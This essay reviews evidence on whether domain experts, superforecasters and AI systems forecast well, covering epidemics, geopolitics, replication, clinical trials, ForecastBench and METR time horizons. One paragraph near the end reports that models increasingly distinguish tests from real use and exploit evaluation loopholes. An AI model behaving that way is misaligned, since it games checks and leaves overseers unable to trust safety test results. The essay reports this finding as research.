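Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared experts with skilled forecasters and found surprisingly few. They are 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but much less sure that they beat experts. In some studies the experts had goals other than accuracy, and in others there were too few experts for a good average. Studies often didn't check that the two groups were the same size, answered the same questions and updated equally often. In the best study, forecasters and health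 professionals did about equally well. Yagudin helps lead a forecasting group, so these doubts go against his own interest.

### Forecasting epidemics

In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople to make four numerical predictions about the effects of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The experts were more accurate than the laypeople as a whole and than the most numerate quarter of them.

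The experts still expected a much smaller pandemic than the one that came. For each prediction, people gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. Three of an expert's four ranges should therefore have contained it, but on average only 1.8 did. Specialist knowledge gave the experts a large advantage over the public, but they were still overconfident.

Practised forecasters are harder to beat than the public. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed infectious-disease modellers 13 times between February and May 2020 and found that the group's average forecast was more consistently accurate than any single expert's. But averaging experts' forecasts did not guarantee that they would beat outsiders. IFP reports that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting US cases and deaths.

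Experts and forecasters can also make the same mistake. From June to September 2020, McAndrew and other colleagues collected monthly vaccine forecasts from both groups. The pooled forecast was accurate about when US regulators would approve a vaccine, but its estimate of how well the vaccines would work was too low, because averaging can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes.

The closest thing to a fair contest was a tournament on infectious diseases that the forecasting company Hypermind and Johns Hopkins University began before the pandemic. Over 15 months, 562 volunteers competed on 61 questions about 19 diseases, with 217 possible answers in total. According to an unpublished analysis by Hypermind, experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts' average. People who were both health experts and experienced forecasters did best.

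IFP takes this as a sign that training experts in forecasting makes them better forecasters than untrained experts and generalists. That may be true, but the tournament can't show it, because nobody randomly assigned experts to practise. Experts who take up forecasting may have been more numerate or open-minded to begin with. All the experts also volunteered to be scored, so a typical epidemiologist might do worse. A health agency can still use the result when choosing whom to ask, because if it can find specialists who already have a forecasting record, it doesn't need to know where their skill came from.

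### How far ahead does skill last?

Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting as a task with almost no valid cues. Yet superforecasters kept their lead for years.

Much of the conflict disappears when the forecasts are grouped by time horizon. Mellers and colleagues studied events that all took place within two years, and tournament questions usually close within months. The Canadian intelligence analysts, who also did well, nearly always forecast less than a year ahead. The experts in Tetlock's 2005 study forecast up to five years ahead, and their accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. A cue can lose its predictive value over longer horizons, as when a government's current majority helps predict the next vote but not the election after next.

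The forecasts on borders and nuclear weapons show how quickly skill fades, because the same people answered for 5, 10 and 25 years. Raw Brier scores exaggerate the decline, since more borders change in 25 years than in 5 and the outcomes are therefore more uncertain. A fairer measure is skill, with the base rate as the reference:

skill = 1 − (forecasters' Brier score / base rate's Brier score)

On borders, specialists and generalists both had a skill of about 33% at 5 and 10 years, and only about 12% at 25. On nuclear status, specialists had about 67% at 10 years and 50% at 25, while generalists had about 33% and 20%. The 5-year nuclear questions included only one country whose status changed, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. These figures are rough because they come from rounded scores, but the contrast is large.

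AUC, the chance that a forecaster rates a case that changed as likelier to change than one that didn't, shows the same pattern. Tetlock and colleagues report that the proliferation specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 over the same range. Specialists predicted nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead better than either group predicted border changes 5 years ahead.

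So Kahneman and Klein's description is too broad. It probably fits a question such as who will be US president in 25 years, which Tetlock and colleagues also consider hopeless, but it doesn't fit every slow change in world politics. However, Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they describe the period as placid. Their results show that some long-range political forecasts are better than guesswork, but not how many.

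Long forecasts also require arithmetic that short ones don't. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance of an event within five years becomes 19% within ten and 41% within twenty-five. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised it too little for the later dates. The proliferation specialists came closest to the right increase, which may account for a little of their advantage.

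Distance may not fully explain the difference in accuracy, because Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters differed in other ways. The experts answered a survey, mostly alone and without feedback. The superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy, worked in teams and could revise their forecasts. Selection and teamwork might have given them an advantage on five-year forecasts as well. Testing this would require giving specialists and superforecasters the same questions, with forecasts ranging from a month to a decade ahead. Old predictions can't replace such a test because many long-range forecasts were too imprecise to score, as Open Philanthropy notes.

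### AI systems and superforecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with the best generalists on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI forecasts of real events and compares them with superforecasters'. Half of its questions come from datasets such as share prices and conflict records, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters on the market questions.

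Failing to find a difference between two forecasters does not show that they are equal. The test gave p = 0.41 for Cassi's system, so the data fit equality well. It gave p-values of about 0.15 for the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, which leaves more room for a real difference.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update. Warren Hatch, the company's head, adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems have answered none of the same questions. The institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was, and it agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that most of the questions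 resolved by April 2026 were short-range.

The company also suspects some AI systems of copying the market price, which forecasters can see on market questions. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had received. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how much forecasters add to those prices. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price alone. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed signs of beating it, and neither lead would be convincing if it had been found by searching all 527 entries. Dominus argues that testing these two separately is fair because others had singled them out beforehand.

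The weaker systems forecast market questions much better when they are given the market price. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 71. The superforecasters, who also saw prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

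A second competition avoids the problem of old human forecasts because Metaculus regularly has its professional forecasters compete against AI bots. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. The Metaculus professionals are skilled forecasters competing against current AI, though Hatch objects that they are not Good Judgment superforecasters.

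De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI is close to the best human forecasters, though he had written a year earlier that it could not compete with them. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. The objections to ForecastBench make it hard to say who is ahead, but both competitions suggest that AI and top humans are roughly equal.

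These results bear on domain knowledge because the leading systems are not specialists in any one field. Cassi's breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and combines them. On questions with short deadlines and plenty of public data, a good generalist method can apparently find most of the knowledge it needs. How much a specialist would add is unknown, because ForecastBench has no group of specialists to compare. (AI progress may be an exception, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that AI experts underestimated it less than superforecasters did.)

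Specialist knowledge is still useful, because AI models learned from what specialists wrote and search it when they forecast. But people without the training can now use that knowledge more easily. In 1997, the reasons to worry about South Asia and North Korea were common knowledge among proliferation experts but not among outsiders. An AI system that reads the field's publications before answering would find those reasons, unless the experts had never written them down.

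## Can scientists predict results in their own field?

Scientists ought to have an advantage over Tetlock's experts, who forecast events they could only watch, because scientists run experiments like the ones they predict and know the earlier results. They also forecast more often than they may realise. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) gives the example of an economist who advises a student to drop part of an experiment because it will find nothing. People seldom write such predictions down, so we rarely learn how accurate they are.

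### Predicting the effects of incentives

DellaVigna and Pope asked people to forecast an experiment in which 9,861 online workers spent ten minutes pressing the "a" and "b" keys in turn, scoring a point for each pair. Each worker got one of 18 incentives, such as a bonus for every hundred points, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people's scores. Forecasters saw the average score under three rates of pay and predicted it for the other 15 incentives. They included 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, as well as 147 economics PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers.

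The academics did well as a group. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by 94 points, about 5% of a typical score. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average, and 96% of them did worse than the group's average forecast. Averaging five academics' forecasts reduced the error to 114 points, which is most of the improvement gained by averaging all of them.

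The choice of the five academics made little difference. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited academics were the most accurate. Neither field nor experience of running studies with online workers made a clear difference. Academics who had published on the topic related to an incentive predicted its effect no better than the others did, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about 5% of the typical error. The academics had expected citations and field to matter, and PhD students did better than they had expected.

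The academics' forecasts were closer to the actual scores than those of the undergraduates, the MBA students and especially the online workers, but all these groups were about equally good at ranking the incentives from weakest to strongest. A typical person's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true one. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged each group's forecasts, the online workers' ranking had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

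Their explanation is a simple model of what goes into a forecast:

forecast = actual result + shared error + personal bias + noise

The shared error is the mistake everyone makes about a given incentive, so averaging their guesses can't remove it. For example, the academics' average was off by more than 200 points for very low pay. Personal bias is one person's tendency to guess too high or too low on everything, and noise is the remaining error.

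Personal bias was common among the online workers. It shifts all of a person's predicted scores up or down by the same amount, so the scores are wrong but their order doesn't change. DellaVigna and Pope estimate that 89% of the academics, but only 32% of the online workers, belonged to a group with little bias and less noise. The rest guessed about 190 points too low on average. The survey may have caused some of this bias, because the sliders for entering forecasts started towards the low end.

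A short test identified good forecasters better than a CV did. One of the 15 incentives was a bonus of four cents per hundred points, and a careful person could work out its effect from the three rates of pay already shown. People who forecast this effect correctly also tended to do better on unrelated incentives. DellaVigna and Pope used clues like this to select the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who then beat the academics by 15% on forecasts that weren't used to select them.

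### When economists know more than the public

Pressing keys is an artificial task, and the forecasters spent only a few minutes on it. DellaVigna and Pope acknowledge that experts might do better in a setting with more economic or institutional detail, such as health insurance. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) studied one such setting in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asking 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of an education policy experiment. The economists were far more accurate about both the average outcomes and the treatment effects. Giving members of the public a well-chosen number to start from improved their forecasts about as much as a university education did, so part of the economists' advantage was probably a better sense of scale.

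Economists can also be wrong about the direction of an effect. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes a study in which researchers gave strangers "lost" wallets and counted how many people tried to return them. Economists predicted return rates of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% for those with $13 and 66% for those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists were right about the $94 wallets but missed the main finding, that people return wallets more often when they hold more money.

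The broadest evidence comes from *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help. Forecasters generally overestimated how large effects would be, though their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects were larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

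### Which findings will hold up?

Researchers have also tried to predict whether a published finding will *replicate*, meaning it will appear again when someone repeats the study with new data. In one project, traders in a prediction market bet on whether 21 social science studies would replicate. According to The Living Library, the final prices implied that 63% would, and 62% did. All 13 studies that replicated also had higher prices than any of the eight that didn't. A random ordering would separate the two groups this way about once in 200,000 tries.

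Other results are less impressive. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) reports that markets in four such projects correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate for 73% of 103 findings, counting a price above 50% as a prediction of success. That accuracy should be compared with the base rate. Only about 25% of replications in social psychology succeed, according to Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), so always predicting failure in that field would be right 75% of the time. This strategy would have done worse on the 103 findings, which came from several fields.

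People without a psychology doctorate can also predict replication results to some extent. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, gave 233 such people short descriptions of 27 well-known findings. Their predictions were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. The markets' 73% is higher but not directly comparable, because it covers a different set of findings and pools many people's judgments, while the laypeople's figures describe individuals.

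Marcoci and colleagues asked 98 people with experience of evaluating social science research and 88 beginners to judge whether the same claims, from early papers about the pandemic, would replicate. Everyone made a private estimate, discussed it with a small group and then revised it. Researchers later ran proper replications of 29 of the claims, and 19 held up. The experienced group classified 61% of the 29 correctly and the beginners 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time.

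The experienced group's forecasts averaged 65%, almost exactly the overall rate, but the group could not tell which claims would fail. Their probabilities had a correlation of only 0.25 with the outcomes, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 29 claims. Their experience was in judging research methods, though, and none of them specialized in all the subjects the claims covered.

Across the studies that Evans and colleagues collected, forecasts correlated with replication at 0.54 for markets and 0.47 for surveys. Predictions seem to get worse when researchers move a finding to a new setting. Marcoci and colleagues report that surveys and markets were both right only 50% of the time in a project that tested whether established theories applied to a new context. In *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2022) asked experts how much the pair's earlier key-pressing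 results would change with different kinds of participants and other changes to the design. Assuming that nothing would change was an excellent predictor, and the experts' forecasts added little to it. The experts had expected the results to vary more between groups of people than they did.

### Cancer researchers and their own specialty

Cancer researchers expected too many findings to hold up. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to predict the results of attempts to repeat experiments on mice. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five repeats that had results found one.

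The experts' Brier scores on these questions averaged 0.55, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Experts did better than trainees on the three experiments that both groups judged (0.43 against 0.51). But experts did worse on work in their own specialty (0.61) than on work outside it (0.52). They were more optimistic about research close to their own.

Those comparisons are weak evidence about skill. All five replications failed, so the most pessimistic person automatically got the best score, and nobody could show an ability to tell good experiments from bad ones. The difference between specialists and other experts was also just short of statistical significance. The study is better evidence that cancer researchers trusted their literature too much. In 2021, when the project published its last results, Rodgers and Collings concluded in *What have we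 learned?* that this kind of research was not as reproducible as it should be.

Some of the same researchers then collected forecasts from 740 scientists about the clinical trials those scientists were about to lead (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022, *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*). The table compares their forecasts with the outcomes known by 2019. The base-rate forecast gives every trial the success rate of similar trials.

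| | Average forecast | How often it happened | Scientists' Brier score | Base-rate Brier score | Scientists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment shows a significant benefit (104 trials) | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Trial recruits enough patients (281 trials) | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Trial finishes on time (536 trials) | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The scientists were too optimistic about everything, especially deadlines. Yet their AUC of 0.76 means that they could often tell which treatments were more likely to work. A funder could therefore use the scientists' ranking of trials but lower their probabilities. This would not help with deadlines, because the scientists could hardly tell which trials were more likely to meet them. Only 17% of the scientists who received the survey answered it, so others may be more realistic.

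### Forecasting a changing society

Social scientists also try to predict changes in society, where far less is held constant than in an experiment. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a project led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann in which social scientists predicted 12 monthly measures of American life, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams received more than three years of past data and made forecasts for the next 12 months. A sample of 802 laypeople saw the same data. In November, 120 teams, some of them new, made forecasts for the next six months.

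To compare measures with different scales, the organisers divided each team's average error by the measure's average month-to-month change in the past data. A score of 1 means the forecasts missed by as much as the measure usually moved in a month. This standard is demanding because the past data came mostly from before the pandemic and many of the forecasts looked several months ahead. In the first round, the scientists' average error was above 1 for every measure.

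Comparing the scientists with other forecasters is fairer. In the first round, the scientists clearly beat the laypeople on four of the 12 measures (life satisfaction, political polarisation and two measures of gender bias). There was no clear difference on the other eight. The organisers also compared the scientists' forecasts with three simple baselines: the historical average, a random walk from the latest value, and a straight line fitted to part of the past data. The scientists beat all three on only one measure in the first round and on five in the second.

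Roughly half the forecasts used theory or intuition alone, and in the first round these were no more accurate than the laypeople's. Forecasts that used past data were more accurate than the laypeople's, and simple statistical models did better than complicated ones.

In this study, teams were slightly more accurate if a member had published on the topic, although this explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Previous experience of forecasting tournaments explained about 1%. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Knowing the topic may have helped more than it did in the cancer study because the teams were predicting a trend and had no colleague's published claim to defend.

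The first year of the pandemic was unusually hard to forecast. Many measures jumped in the first six months and then drifted back, so forecasts that stayed close to the latest figures were worse for the near months than for the later ones. The results may therefore understate how well social scientists can forecast in calmer times. But the organisers had chosen topics on which existing theories made predictions about disease or isolation, so those theories should have been useful then.

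### Why doing research may not teach prediction

Scientists get a lot of feedback, but much of it comes from journals, which prefer successful studies. Suppose the researchers in a field test 100 ideas, and ten are right. If they have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, they will get eight true successes and four or five false ones. If journals print only the successes, readers will see about a dozen positive results and none of the 88 or so failures. They will come to believe that experiments in their field usually work, even though seven in eight fail.

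The same filter makes effects look too large. Suppose a treatment raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and researchers compare 50 people who had it with 50 who did not. The estimate has a standard error of 0.2, so a positive estimate will be statistically significant only if it is above about 0.39, which is nearly double the true effect. Someone who learned from papers filtered this way would predict effects that are too large but might still rank them correctly, which is the pattern DellaVigna and Vivalt found. The Forecasting Collaborative also names exaggerated effects in the literature as a possible reason for its teams' errors.

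Journals also favour surprising results, which can make a reader's feeling that a result is implausible a useful cue to whether it will replicate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, Hoogeveen and colleagues concluded that counterintuitive findings were the least likely to replicate. Laypeople may have predicted replications better than chance because sensing that a result is implausible takes no training.

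But publication filtering can't explain everything. The scientists running clinical trials should have known from their own experience that trials run late, whatever the journals printed. They may have been hopeful, or reluctant to give a low probability to a deadline they had just announced. Trials also take years, so even a senior researcher has seen few of them finish.

Scientists' training is another possible cause. The Forecasting Collaborative points out that social science students learn to estimate effects within a sample, but many never study how to predict new data. Shmueli drew the same distinction between explaining and predicting. Social scientists also mostly study individuals and small groups, often in laboratories. An effect that is real in a laboratory may be too weak to notice in a whole country, where many other things are changing at once.

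Scientists rarely record their forecasts, which leaves them open to hindsight bias. Recording forecasts is a necessary first step, but one round of feedback may not improve them much. After six months, the Forecasting Collaborative showed its original teams how their forecasts compared with what had happened. Those who updated their forecasts did no better in the second round than newcomers with the same data. Both groups improved on the earlier forecasts, apparently because they now had data from the pandemic.

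### Language models as forecasters of science

In 2024 Luo and colleagues reported that language models, which are trained on far more papers than any scientist has read, were better than neuroscientists at telling the real summary of a study from a copy with altered results. This task resembles choosing between two stated outcomes, as AI researchers do when they guess which of two methods will score higher.

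A newer test suggests that models do much worse at other kinds of scientific forecast. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked which of several approaches would produce an advance 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen at all, and no model did much better than a coin toss on those questions. GPT-5.4 also predicted that advances would come nine and a half months later, on average, than they did.

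Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason well about science without being able to forecast it. The yes-or-no results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. GPT-5.4 was right only about 50% of the time even on advances published before its training data ended, so difficulty predicting the future can't fully explain its poor score. The researchers created the questions with the answer "no" by altering details of real findings, and telling the altered findings from the real ones is partly a test of very specific knowledge.

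One question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of compound strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without making the side effects worse. GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear in time. The finding had appeared, so the answer counted as wrong. The reasoning was still sensible, because most findings that anyone could describe in such detail never appear. Wu and colleagues started from findings that had appeared, which is another form of publication filtering. This also affects predictions of dates. Every advance in the set had arrived by March 2026, so the set leaves out any that took longer than expected, and a forecaster whose dates were right on average for all advances would seem to predict these too late.

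Newer models have replaced the six that Wu and colleagues tested, and comparing those models' scores with chance doesn't show how scientists would do on the same questions. A better test would collect forecasts from both models and scientists on experiments that are planned but not finished, including those that will fail, before anyone knows the results. For social science, the Social Science Prediction Platform, where DellaVigna and Vivalt got their data, has already collected more than 76,000 human predictions about 150 studies.

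## Which AI forecasting questions have the features that reward expertise?

AI researchers make forecasts every week when they decide which experiments are worth running. The AI forecasts that attract public attention are about much larger questions, such as when machines will match people at most kinds of work. News reports call people who answer either kind of question "AI experts", but someone could be very good at answering one kind and bad at answering the other.

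The table gives rough ratings of five kinds of AI question on the features that mattered in other fields. A *benchmark* is a standard set of test problems for AI models.

| Question | Stability of cues | Similar past cases | Time to resolution | Clarity of outcome | Private information | Closest studied domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two methods will win on a benchmark | Fairly high | Thousands | Days to months | High | Unpublished trial runs | Results of experiments |
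| A benchmark score a year ahead | Medium, until the trend breaks | Dozens | One year | High, if the benchmark stays in use | Unreleased models | Social trends a year ahead |
| A company's releases or revenue | Medium | A few per company | Weeks to a year | High for revenue, medium for releases | A great deal | Company sales |
| The year AI reaches a broad human-level ability | Low | None | Years to decades | Low | Some | Border changes 25 years ahead |
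| Catastrophe this century | Very low | None | Up to 74 years | Low, except for extinction | Little | Use of nuclear weapons |

A researcher predicting which of two training methods will score higher is in much the same position as the economists who predicted the results of the key-pressing experiment. The researcher also has an advantage over someone who only reads papers, because people who run experiments see unpublished failures.

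Access to inside information matters more than expertise when forecasting a company's revenue. An accountant at an AI company may predict its sales better than a famous AI scientist elsewhere, much as a planner who knows about next month's discount can improve on a sales software forecast. Employees also see models before the public does. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an Anthropic employee proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 using the company's internal models. Outsiders can't make up for lacking such information by knowing more about AI.

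Forecasting the year of human-level AI is harder, partly because people have to agree on what would count. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an unusually precise definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even then, the question resolves by vote, when more than half of the institute's panel agree that such a system exists. In spring 2026 the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050.

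Six months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The different definitions and the news in between can't easily explain a gap of two decades. If the field had reliable cues for this question, informed people would probably disagree less.

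Forecasters of catastrophe also have no past cases to learn from, and their warnings can change the outcome. If a warning persuades governments to act and no disaster follows, the forecaster will look wrong. Tests of whether models are safe may also be getting less informative. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes a good test result weaker evidence that a model will behave well outside the test.

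### Scaling laws

The questions about methods and benchmark scores do have regularities that a specialist could learn. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. A *scaling law* is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use more computing power, or *compute*. Hoffmann and colleagues published a well-known version, the Chinchilla formula, in 2022:

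loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants estimated from earlier models. With the 2022 estimates, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion words or word fragments of training text should have a loss of about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute and should lower the loss to about 1.81.

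A developer can use this regularity to estimate the result of an expensive training run from several cheap ones. However, forecasting questions are rarely about loss, and the formula doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 1.81 will be able to do.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure closer to what people want to know. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an AI succeeds at in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

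METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the AI has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person two and a half hours. The 80% horizon can therefore be several times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a forecaster has to check which success rate a question uses.

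From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November 2026. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that by then the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

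The trend is strong, but its speed has changed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table shows how much the choice of period affects a forecast.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 3.3 times | 11 times |
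| 135 days (2025) | 6.5 times | 42 times |
| 3.6 months (latest) | 10 times | 102 times |

Two people can extrapolate from the same chart and differ ninefold about the horizon two years ahead.

The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is therefore safer to forecast whether the horizon will keep doubling quickly than whether it will pass 100 hours by a certain date.

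The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the past growth in time horizons may reflect models moving quickly through this easier range.

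Anyone can extend the line on METR's chart, so knowing about the trend gives a specialist no advantage. To predict better than this extrapolation, the specialist has to understand what drives the trend well enough to judge when it is likely to change.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, propose such an explanation. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. Both compute and horizons had grown at steady rates since 2019. From this, Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

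future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If the growth rate of compute halved, the horizon would take 14 months to double instead of seven. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. In two families of models, horizons rose with training compute roughly as the rule predicts, though they levelled off a little for the largest models.

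The rule assumes that a shortage of researchers doesn't hold back progress, which would mean that AI that does research can't speed it up much. Lifland and colleagues think AI is already speeding it up. They cite a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. A compute slowdown would bend the trend down and automated research would bend it up, so a specialist has to judge which effect will be stronger. At the latest rate of doubling, AI would go from week-long to month-long tasks by about the middle of 2027.

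### What breaks the trends

Benchmarks stop measuring progress when models can do nearly all the problems. METR's earlier set had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The answer to a forecasting question about the exact horizon at the end of the year could therefore depend more on which tasks METR added than on how good the models were.

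Hard benchmarks can have the opposite flaw, because a score based on very few problems swings widely. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concerned the hardest section of a programming benchmark. That section had 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. According to a note on the page, the four leading models had solved just one problem each at the time of the survey, and three different problems between them.

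Developers also train models towards the skills that benchmarks test. *Reinforcement learning* rewards a model for correct answers, so it works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. That acceleration is useful for forecasting programming scores but misleading as a guide to how well AI will do at work that is harder to grade.

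METR has begun to measure this difference. For its November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark results with data from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam acknowledges several objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Accounting for them might shrink the gap, but it would have to shrink enormously before anyone could use a benchmark horizon to forecast what AI will do in an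 office.

Changes in method can break a trend even when the benchmark is sound. Bengio and colleagues say that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more compute to work through a problem before answering. The Chinchilla formula covers only initial training, so a researcher who used it to predict how much each new generation would improve, without accounting for these later techniques, would have underestimated recent models.

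Experts who see a new method coming can still get the timing wrong. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. That might have meant eight-hour horizons by August, but GPT-5, the leading model that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. Greenblatt's reasons may have been right even though a forecast of eight hours by August would have been too early.

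### Open problems in mathematics

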